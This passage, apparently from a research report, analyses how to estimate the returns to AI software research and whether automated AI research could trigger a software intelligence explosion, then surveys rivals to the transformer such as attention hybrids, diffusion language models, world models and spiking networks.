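A is software efficiency, I is research effort per year and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. The returns parameter is r = λ/β.

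If efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A and effort at a steady rate g_I, the left side of the equation is constant. The right side must be constant too, so βg_A = λg_I, and g_A/g_I equals λ/β. The simplest estimate of r is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. (In steady growth, yearly and cumulative effort grow at the same rate, so it doesn't matter which one the estimate uses.)

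### Why a value above 1 matters

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first researcher takes two months to write the two papers needed to double efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, two researchers take three months. If the third needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half.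 If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the last, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the growth before then.

Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 35% longer at r = 0.7 and 37% shorter at r = 3. Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months.

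A higher θ also speeds up research, but it leaves r unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction in a different model, where higher research productivity can accelerate progress without making it self-amplifying. Faster progress after a successor overtakes its predecessor is therefore not enough to show that r has risen.

### Current estimates

The best data come from the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted each update's gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1.

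For four other fields, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate each, which it compared with the number of people publishing relevant work:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Linear programming (optimization under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

None of the four estimates of r is significantly above 1. For image recognition, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4. The feedback loop depends on how efficiently AI researchers can be run, but two of the estimates measure something slightly different. The image-recognition estimate measures the computing needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures the amount of training experience. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates r for the whole American economy at about 0.25.

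Forethought raised these estimates to account for two kinds of progress they miss. It allowed up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, and perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. Its best guess was then 1 to 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with constant hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the result as much as the data does.

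Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used the simple ratio in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They took algorithmic efficiency in language models to be tripling each year, and research staff and computing chips to be roughly tripling too, which gives ln 3/ln 3, or 1. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

Uncertainty in the efficiency figure alone leaves a wide range for r. The figure comes from a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If effort triples each year, that interval corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 1.5. A newer estimate, which covers the whole process of making a model, is a tenfold gain each year, which would make r about 2.1.

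Cunningham and colleagues use r to calculate when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. Their condition also allows for AI that does only part of the research:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points the index gains when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. If r is 1, u has to exceed 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold boost from AI after the index had risen 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high, so on these figures the condition is not met.

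But if r were 2, the threshold would be about 8%, and 9% would be enough. If r were 0.5, the threshold would be 31%. So a twofold error in r can reverse the conclusion.

### How trailing research distorts the estimate

The argument that an overtaking causes such errors has four premises:

1. Some research effort goes to a challenger that is still behind.
2. The challenger improves, but the frontier doesn't move, because the frontier is the higher of the two performance curves.
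3. Estimates of r compare the growth of the frontier with the growth of total effort, so before the crossover they miss the challenger's gains.
4. Around the crossover, effort moves to the challenger from a small base. The challenger's cumulative effort then grows much faster than the total.

If all four hold, r measured on the frontier before the crossover underestimates what research will yield later, and r measured just after the crossover overestimates it.

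Economists have run into a version of this problem. Erdil and colleagues quote Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who wanted to study the falling price of light but left it out because they could not build a matching data series for the research behind it. That research included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes, among other things, and they did not know how to capture it all.

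In the following invented example, the challenger's own r is 1 throughout. It starts six doublings behind the incumbent, with 1/128 of a unit of cumulative effort. Performance is in doublings above the incumbent's starting level:

| Total effort | Challenger's part | Incumbent's performance | Challenger's performance | Frontier | r measured on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/128 | 0 | −6 | 0 | |
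| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | about 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | about 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 28 | about 1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 60 | about 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.1 |

In the first period, total effort doubles twice and the frontier doubles once, so measured r is 0.5. The challenger's effort doubles five times, from 1/128 to 1/4, and its performance also doubles five times. None of this progress shows on the frontier because the challenger is still two doublings behind.

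In the second period, total effort doubles once, while the challenger's effort and performance both double four times, from 1/4 to 4. The first two doublings of performance bring the challenger up to the frontier and the last two raise the frontier, so measured r is now 2. In Forethought's model, the measured r from the first period implies that each software doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the measured r from the second implies that each takes 29% less time. At the challenger's true r of 1, every doubling would take equally long.

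The high reading can't last, because it depends on the challenger's effort growing faster than the total. While the challenger leads,

measured r = challenger's r × (its share of current effort ÷ its share of cumulative effort)

If the challenger gets 94% of the new effort throughout the second period, its share of cumulative effort is only about 21% at the crossover, and measured r briefly reaches 4.5. By the end of the period, its cumulative share is 50% and measured r has fallen to 1.9. The last three rows of the table assume that all further effort goes to the challenger. As its cumulative share approaches 100%, measured r approaches 1.

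### Where the distortion could be in the real estimates

The image-recognition estimate uses data from 2012 to 2022, starting when neural networks were taking over the field, and measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. If that number includes people who switched from hand-designed features to neural networks, effort on neural networks grew faster than the count, and the estimate of 1.4 is too high. The language-model study also covers a change of approach, from LSTMs to transformers, so some of the progress it measured may not be repeatable within the transformer.

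In computer chess, the count of research effort leaves out some of the work on the challenger, neural networks. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when it gained a neural network, but counting tests of changes to Stockfish misses the earlier work on such networks for shogi and in rival chess programs. Erdil and colleagues ask more generally whether to count only people who work on the best chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrow count usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from a lower base, and that makes r look smaller.

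These are possible biases of unknown size. A more basic weakness of the estimates is that often no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming effort has no effect, according to Erdil and colleagues.

### If little effort goes to trailing work

A sceptic could argue that challengers get too little of the effort to affect r. In the example, the challenger gets only 8% of the effort in the first period. Leaving that effort out would raise measured r from 0.50 to 0.52, the incumbent's own r.

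The effort that seems wasted on the challenger hardly affects the estimate of returns measured at the frontier. That estimate is almost correct for the incumbent technology, but it is misleading when used to forecast a period in which the challenger leads. The challenger can make large hidden gains even with a small share of total effort, because doubling a small effort takes few extra resources.

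But effort on the challenger has to keep doubling. If it had gone from 1/128 of a unit to only 1/64, the challenger would have gained one doubling and ended the first period still six behind. Before correcting r, a forecaster should therefore count how many times effort on the challenger has doubled, rather than look at its share of total effort.

### If hardware explains the gains

Faster hardware may account for much of the apparent returns to AI research. Researchers with more computing power can run more and larger experiments and try ideas that only work at a larger scale. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, possibly because software progress depends on hardware.

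Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimate that allowing for computing bottlenecks cuts effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. They assume that experimental computing accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of research inputs. If AI multiplied only research labour, it would produce about a third of the progress that comes from increasing all the inputs together. In the worked example, this would lower the challenger's r from 1 to about 0.33 on fixed hardware.

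It is unsettled whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data from AI companies. In the first, labour and computing power are strong substitutes. The second accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models, and it finds that labour and computing power are strong complements, so adding labour alone hardly helps.

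Forethought replies that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more experiments. It adds that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. This reply works better for improvements to the incumbent than for challengers, because small experiments can rank two designs in the wrong order, as the curves for LSTMs and transformers suggest.

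Those curves also show how growth in hardware can look like software progress in the data. If the LSTM's computing grows a hundredfold, the transformer's advantage rises by a factor of about 3.6, nearly two doublings, with no further research. This is probably the most serious of the objections, because new methods in AI have tended to overtake old ones when computing was growing quickly.

### If most challengers fail

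Counting hidden gains only for the challengers that won would repeat the survivorship bias of earlier sections. Suppose that failed challengers in the example also absorbed 4 units of effort in the first period and 4 more in the second. Total effort then goes from 1 to 8 to 16, which is four doublings, while the frontier still gains three. The return over both periods is therefore 0.75, but it would be 1 if the failed challengers' effort were left out.

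Before the crossover, nobody knows whether the challenger will succeed. Suppose that at the end of the first period, a forecaster gives it a 20% chance of overtaking the incumbent as in the table, where the next doubling of total effort raises the frontier by 2 doublings. If it stalls instead and the effort goes back to the incumbent, the frontier rises by about 0.5 doublings. The expected gain is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.8 doublings. This is more than the measured 0.5 but much less than the 2 that someone would calculate after a success.

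### A procedure for the correction

1. Define the competing paradigms, meaning basic approaches such as the LSTM and the transformer, before looking at the results. Decide also how to count hybrids.
2. Record cumulative effort and performance for each paradigm separately. Performance should be on one measure and at several fixed amounts of computing, so that growth in scale doesn't pass for research.
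3. Include the failures. One way is to list every approach that researchers were pursuing at some early date and follow all of them, including those that nobody mentions any more.
4. Estimate r within each paradigm by dividing its performance doublings by its own effort doublings. The starting effort needs particular care. If the challenger in the example had really started with 1/64 of a unit, its r in the first period would be 1.25.
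5. Estimate r across paradigms by dividing the frontier's doublings by the doublings of all effort, over a period that extends well beyond the crossover on both sides.
6. Repeat the estimates with different assumptions about how much of the gain came from hardware, and about work that helps several paradigms at once.

For the example with failures, the report would give an r of 0.52 within the incumbent, 1 within the challenger and 0.75 across paradigms. The last figure is sensitive to the period. If the challenger had started seven doublings behind, the frontier would have gained only two doublings by the end of the second period, and r across paradigms would be 0.5.

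Which figure to use depends on what automated researchers can do. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures. If so, the return within the incumbent paradigm is the better guide at first. Progress within the incumbent can also stop early. If a model splits its computing equally between two processes, and AI removes almost all the computing one of them needs, total efficiency only doubles. The return across paradigms becomes relevant once AI can also find and develop challengers.

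### The missing data

Nobody outside the AI labs can make this correction properly today. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on running AI models for research, although OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding with AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Public staff numbers mostly don't separate researchers from other employees, and the amount of computing used to train models since 2024 is uncertain.

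Data on experiments are especially lacking. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. Any work on challengers falls in the other 90%, whose composition is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish their spending on experiments by domain. Separate figures for transformers and other designs would make it possible to estimate r for each.

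Outsiders can still count authors and papers for each design and train small versions at several sizes. This would give rough measures of effort and performance over time, though it would miss unpublished work. To separate the effects of research and hardware, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

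## Present-day AI approaches that trail transformers

Researchers have trained transformers and their rivals at several sizes on the same data, which provides some of the measurements a forecaster needs. A transformer language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right. In each layer, attention compares the current token with every earlier one and collects information from those that matter. The model must store a record of all the earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text, and the total computation grows with the square of the length.

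Each rival changes a different part of the standard transformer language model. State-space and linear-attention models replace attention, and diffusion models drop the left-to-right order. World models predict something other than words. Recursive networks run the same few layers many times, and spiking networks change the signals that pass between units. The diffusion models, recursive networks and many of the world models below still use transformer layers, so they compete with the usual way of using the transformer rather than the transformer itself.

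### State-space and linear-attention models

These models replace the growing record with a summary of fixed size. Mamba is the best-known state-space model. Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention design, keeps its summary in a matrix S and updates it after each token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The vector k is a key, or label, and v is the content to store under it. The factor α, between 0 and 1, fades everything stored so far. The term in brackets, where I is the identity matrix, erases what S held under the same key. It erases that content completely if β is one half and reverses the sign of that content if β is larger. The layer then adds the new content. To read from the summary, it multiplies S by another vector, the query.

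In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the memory each kind of layer needs in a 7-billion-parameter model. A full attention layer needs 512 mebibytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 mebibyte for a text of any length. The LSTM also had a fixed-size memory, but it had to process training text one step at a time, whereas these newer layers can process it in parallel on GPUs.

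But a small summary can't hold everything. When Merrill and colleagues asked small models to recall one entry from a list of 128 zeros and ones, a pure Gated DeltaNet model was right 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the transformer was nearly perfect. The Gated DeltaNet model did better than the transformer when the models had to follow a long series of changes to a program's variables.

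In the same group's training runs at sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, pure Gated DeltaNet predicted test data slightly better than the transformer at every size. Pure Mamba-2 fell behind at the largest size, with 0.718 bits per byte against the transformer's 0.682 (lower is better). At 7 billion parameters, Falcon Mamba and the transformer Olmo 3 used nearly the same training compute, but Olmo 3 scored 54.6 against 33.7 in mathematics and 30.9 against 14.6 in code. This comparison is weaker because the two models were trained on different data. It is therefore unclear whether the gap for pure models narrows with scale, and the answer depends on which recurrent layer they use.

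### Models that mix attention with recurrent layers

Most developers who use these recurrent layers keep some attention layers too. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that hybrids with relatively few attention layers often match or outperform full-attention models. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the linear recurrent layers build the query that the attention layers use to recall earlier text.

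Olmo Hybrid is the best controlled test. Merrill and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, replaced three of every four attention layers in the Olmo 3 design with Gated DeltaNet. At 7 billion parameters, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

The hybrid's new layers replaced sliding-window layers, which look back only about 4,000 tokens, so part of the gain may come from removing a restriction that some other transformers don't have. On a test with 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 against Olmo 3's 70.9, but it used a newer method for handling positions in long texts. With the same method as Olmo 3, it scored 76.9. On texts of 4,000 tokens, it did slightly worse than Olmo 3.

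To see how the advantage changes with scale, Merrill and colleagues fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to each design, where L is loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. The fitted curves imply that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. But the exponents of the two designs are statistically indistinguishable. With the exponents held equal, B is 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and that difference alone implies a saving of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, at every size. The evidence for an advantage is good, while the evidence that it grows is weak. At 10²² FLOP, the 95% interval for the projected difference in loss includes zero.

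The reason hybrids learn faster is also uncertain. Merrill and colleagues argue that it is because hybrids can represent more kinds of computation, such as running code. However, a version without the sign reversal, which they expected to be less capable, improved about as well with scale.

Commercial developers mostly want speed. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2 layers with what *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes as "a select few" attention layers. The speeds in this table come from NVIDIA's own reports, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026):

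| Hybrid | Total parameters | Layers with attention | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | 25% | Same MMLU score from 49% fewer training tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 15% | 2.2 and 3.3 times the speed of two models of similar size |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | A few | Up to 2.2 times the speed of GPT-OSS-120B |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | A few | 1.6 to 5.9 times the speed of three large open models |

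NVIDIA says Ultra is about as accurate as the three models in its comparison. But it ran Ultra on different software from the others and chose a setting with very long outputs, which suits a hybrid. The smallest margin, 1.6, is over Qwen 3.5, which is also a hybrid.

The largest hybrid is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It uses a linear-attention layer called Kimi Delta Attention alongside full attention. In Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear, a quarter of the layers used full attention. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous model, but that figure combines the effects of all the changes to design, data and training. At its release in July 2026, K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

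Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a cyberattack test described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), K3 completed the scenario once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed it six or seven times. This gap is weak evidence about attention, because the companies also differ in data and computing power. The closed models' developers don't publish their designs, so some of those models could already be hybrids.

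Models with recurrent layers lacked support for prefix caching, in which a server reuses its work on text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. Caching is harder for a recurrent layer because it keeps only its latest summary of the text, while an attention layer keeps a record that can be cut off at any token and reused. Moonshot wrote an implementation for vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and reports reusing more than 90% of the input in coding work. Software support for pure recurrent models is still patchy. Merrill and colleagues had to use older versions of a standard library to run two recurrent models.

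In the controlled test at 7 billion parameters, the recurrent layers have already won under the component rule for scoring hybrids, but not under the removal rule, because the model would lose much of its recall without attention.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks by predicting a random share of hidden tokens from the rest of the text. To write, it starts with only blanks and fills in the tokens to which it assigns the highest probability, often several at a time. An ordinary language model rereads its parameters from memory for every new token, which leaves much of the GPU idle. Filling in several tokens per pass uses that spare capacity.

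A study from 2025 estimated that a diffusion model needs 16 times the training compute of an ordinary transformer to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, repeated the comparison at Cornell and Amazon with about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. At 10²⁰ FLOP they found:

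| Diffusion design | Training compute as a multiple of the transformer's |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, old scoring method | 17.8 |
| The same models, exact scoring | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, separate reader and writer | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, separate reader and writer | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, separate reader and writer | 3.0 |

The old method scored the models on random word orders that they never use when generating text. The other reductions come from changes to the models. A block-based model generates text from left to right, one block at a time, and uses diffusion only within each block. In the last three designs, one part of the network processes the finished text and another fills in the current block, which reduces the compute needed for training.

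The drop from 12.8 to 4.6 is about one and a half doublings of training efficiency. It did not move the performance frontier, so it is a current example of the hidden progress described in the previous section. But smaller blocks also make a diffusion model more like an ordinary transformer, and with blocks of one token it would generate text in the same order as one.

The gap hardly narrows with scale. On the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the multiple by 14% for models that work on the whole text, and by 2% to 6% for designs with a separate reader and writer. If extended far beyond the data, the curve for whole-text diffusion would cross the transformer's near 10³⁷ FLOP, more compute than anyone could plausibly assemble. Wang and colleagues tested two of the block designs at three times their largest original compute budget, and the gap remained. But their budgets cover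 only a fiftyfold range, less than the hundredfold range suggested earlier for trusting a slope.

Diffusion could still win on cost. Developers of open models report about 2.5 times the writing speed of ordinary models at similar accuracy, and commercial developers report up to ten times. Suppose that training an ordinary model costs 1 unit, running it over its lifetime costs S units, and diffusion cuts the running cost by a factor of 2.5. At a training multiple of 4.6, diffusion is cheaper overall when

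4.6 + S/2.5 < 1 + S

so S has to exceed 6. At a multiple of 7.8 it has to exceed about 11. A model with enough users could reach that, although the true speed gain depends on the block size.

Diffusion models also do better when training text is scarce. Two studies cited by Wang and colleagues found that diffusion models eventually overtake ordinary models when both train repeatedly on the same limited text. If developers run out of new text before they run out of computing power, this could give diffusion models an advantage in general capability. Amazon, NVIDIA and the startup Inception Labs are among those working on the approach, and LLaDA2.0 scales it to 100 billion parameters.

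### World models that predict representations

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, often depending on what a robot or program does. Some world models generate the next video frames pixel by pixel. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, works differently:

1. An encoder turns what the camera sees into a list of numbers, called a representation.
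2. A predictor takes that representation and a possible action, and predicts the representation of the next moment.
3. To plan, the program tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one that ends closest to the representation of the goal.

The model doesn't have to predict details that don't matter, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A known risk is collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same representation, making the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

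*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that these models plan well because they predict representations and use information about actions. It also notes that one newer variant, which handles several possible futures, has worked only on toy problems. *UniJEPA* (2026) describes a 15-million-parameter model that trains on one GPU in a few hours, and reports that it plans up to tens of times faster than models that generate video. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the choice to predict representations but showed that current models are brittle.

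The largest models of this type are probably those in *RoboJEPA* (2026), which have up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on about 2.87 million recorded movement sequences from 12 robot platforms. Its scaling laws describe how the robot models improve with size, but don't compare them with language models at equal compute, because the two do different jobs. Nobody can date a performance crossover until both kinds of model are evaluated on the same test. The robot models mainly lack data on actions and their consequences, since robotics has no equivalent of the web's text.

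Investors are funding this work before it yields products. LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company is starting with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. If he is right, total funding for "world models" will overstate how much work is going into this approach.

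### Small recursive networks

The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and only two layers. It starts with a puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and working notes stored as numbers. The network updates the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported that its model solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. The model outscored most large language models at the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. The paper won first place in the paper category of the 2025 ARC Prize, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

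Large language models have since passed the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Tiny Recursive Model's remaining advantages are that it is small and needs little data. Its predecessor learned such puzzles from about 1,000 examples.

These are also specialist networks that can't hold a conversation or write a program. The largest well-known one, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has 27 million parameters, and no one has compared it with a general language model at equal training compute. There is no known way to train such loops on ordinary text at scale. If someone finds one, the result will probably be an improved transformer, because the repeated part is already a stack of transformer blocks, as *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) explains. *Universal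 Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses that credit the repetition for most of the gains, which would make the idea easy to adopt. Samsung employs Jolicoeur-Martineau, but the models are so cheap that funding is hardly an obstacle.

### Spiking networks on neuromorphic chips

Units in an ordinary neural network pass on numbers at every step, while a unit in a spiking network adds up its input and sends a brief pulse only when the total passes a threshold. Neuromorphic chips, which place memory and computation together as the brain does, can save energy because they do little work for units that send no pulse.

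*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to build a spiking language model. Developers can convert an ordinary network that has already been trained, which usually preserves accuracy but needs many time steps. They can also train a spiking model directly, using a smooth approximation of the all-or-nothing pulse so that backpropagation works. SpikeGPT, the first directly trained spiking language model, had at most 216 million parameters.

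Converting existing language models has produced much larger spiking networks. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes two earlier models built this way, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Most of their training compute therefore went into the original transformers, so they can't show how spiking networks compare with transformers when both are trained from scratch. The smaller model produced its first token more than 100 times faster on inputs of 4 million tokens, but most of that gain probably comes from its linear attention rather than its spiking. The reported energy saving of more than 40 times is theoretical.

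The effect of scale on spiking language models is unclear. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) found that models converted to spiking networks became unacceptably worse above 300 million parameters. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that scored 43.6% on one group of tests, against 44.3% for an ordinary model of similar size, while using an estimated 17% or so of the energy. But such estimates often leave out some of the energy used. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) notes that these omitted uses can dominate on real chips, and does not claim an energy advantage for the whole system.

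*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a test on actual hardware. A language model on Intel's Loihi 2 chips used up to ten times less energy than on small GPUs meant for devices, and ran up to four times as fast. Spiking models still need a neuromorphic system that can compete with the GPUs in data centres, along with the software to program it. Public research funds provide much of the money. For example, Pan, Chou and colleagues (2025) thank the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's national science foundation and a neuromorphic-chip company in *SpikingBrain*.

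### Whether AI needs a successor

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build world models because he thinks language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* gives his main reasons:

- Language models learn which words are likely to come next, so they imitate the structure of language without grounding in the physical world.
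- Real intelligence starts with action, and the physical world is too chaotic for methods designed for text.
- Language models have no lasting memory. They work within a fixed window of text and don't learn from new experience.

He accepts that they are becoming very good at writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

The counterargument is that language models keep acquiring abilities. The record on Epoch AI's index was still climbing steadily in June 2026. That alone doesn't answer LeCun's argument, since the index leans towards mathematics and programming, where he expects progress. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of his point about action, because a program has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. The best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%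 on the standard version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

These environments are still simple and digital, so learning one doesn't show that a language model could run an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun's point about memory is stronger. Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens at once, but its parameters are unchanged when the session ends. The disagreement is about whether developers can add physical skills and lasting memory to language models, as they added images and long reasoning, or whether these need a system that learns differently from the start. Nothing published so far settles it. A good test would be to have both kinds of model learn the same new physical tasks from the same amount of experience.

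Transformers could remain in use even if LeCun is right, because JEPA encoders are often transformers. A successor can also win without being necessary. Hybrids, for example, are spreading because they are cheaper to run.

### The candidates against the checks

Each chance below is a judgement of how likely it is that a model built mainly on the approach will lead Epoch AI's index at the end of 2030, among models whose design is public. Most are far below the 40% base rate, which applies to products on the market and has no deadline. The index is a poor measure for world models. JEPA-type models have an estimated chance of about 30% of leading in planning robot movements by the same date.

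| Candidate | Against a transformer at equal training compute | Gap with scale | Missing complements | Who pays | Chance | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention hybrids | Ahead at 7 billion parameters | Lead steady or growing | Mostly supplied | NVIDIA, Moonshot AI, Allen Institute for AI | 70% | The lead disappears in a controlled test above 30 billion parameters |
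| Pure state-space and linear-attention models | About level at 1 billion | Unclear | A remedy for weak recall, software support | Mostly developers of hybrids | 3% | A pure model matches a hybrid on recall at 7 billion parameters |
| Diffusion language models | Need 3 to 13 times the compute | Narrows slightly | Serving software | Amazon, NVIDIA, Inception Labs | 7% | The multiple falls below 1.5 with blocks of 8 or more, or new training text runs out |
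| JEPA-type world models | No shared test | Unknown | Data on actions and their results | Investors in AMI Labs | 3% | One beats a language model at learning new physical tasks from equal experience |
| Small recursive networks | No general comparison | Unknown | A way to train on ordinary text | Samsung | 2% | A looped model beats a transformer on general text at 1 billion parameters or more |
| Spiking networks | No comparison from scratch | Conflicting results | Large neuromorphic systems and software | Public research funds, Intel | 1% | Measured energy for a whole system falls tenfold below a data-centre GPU at equal accuracy |
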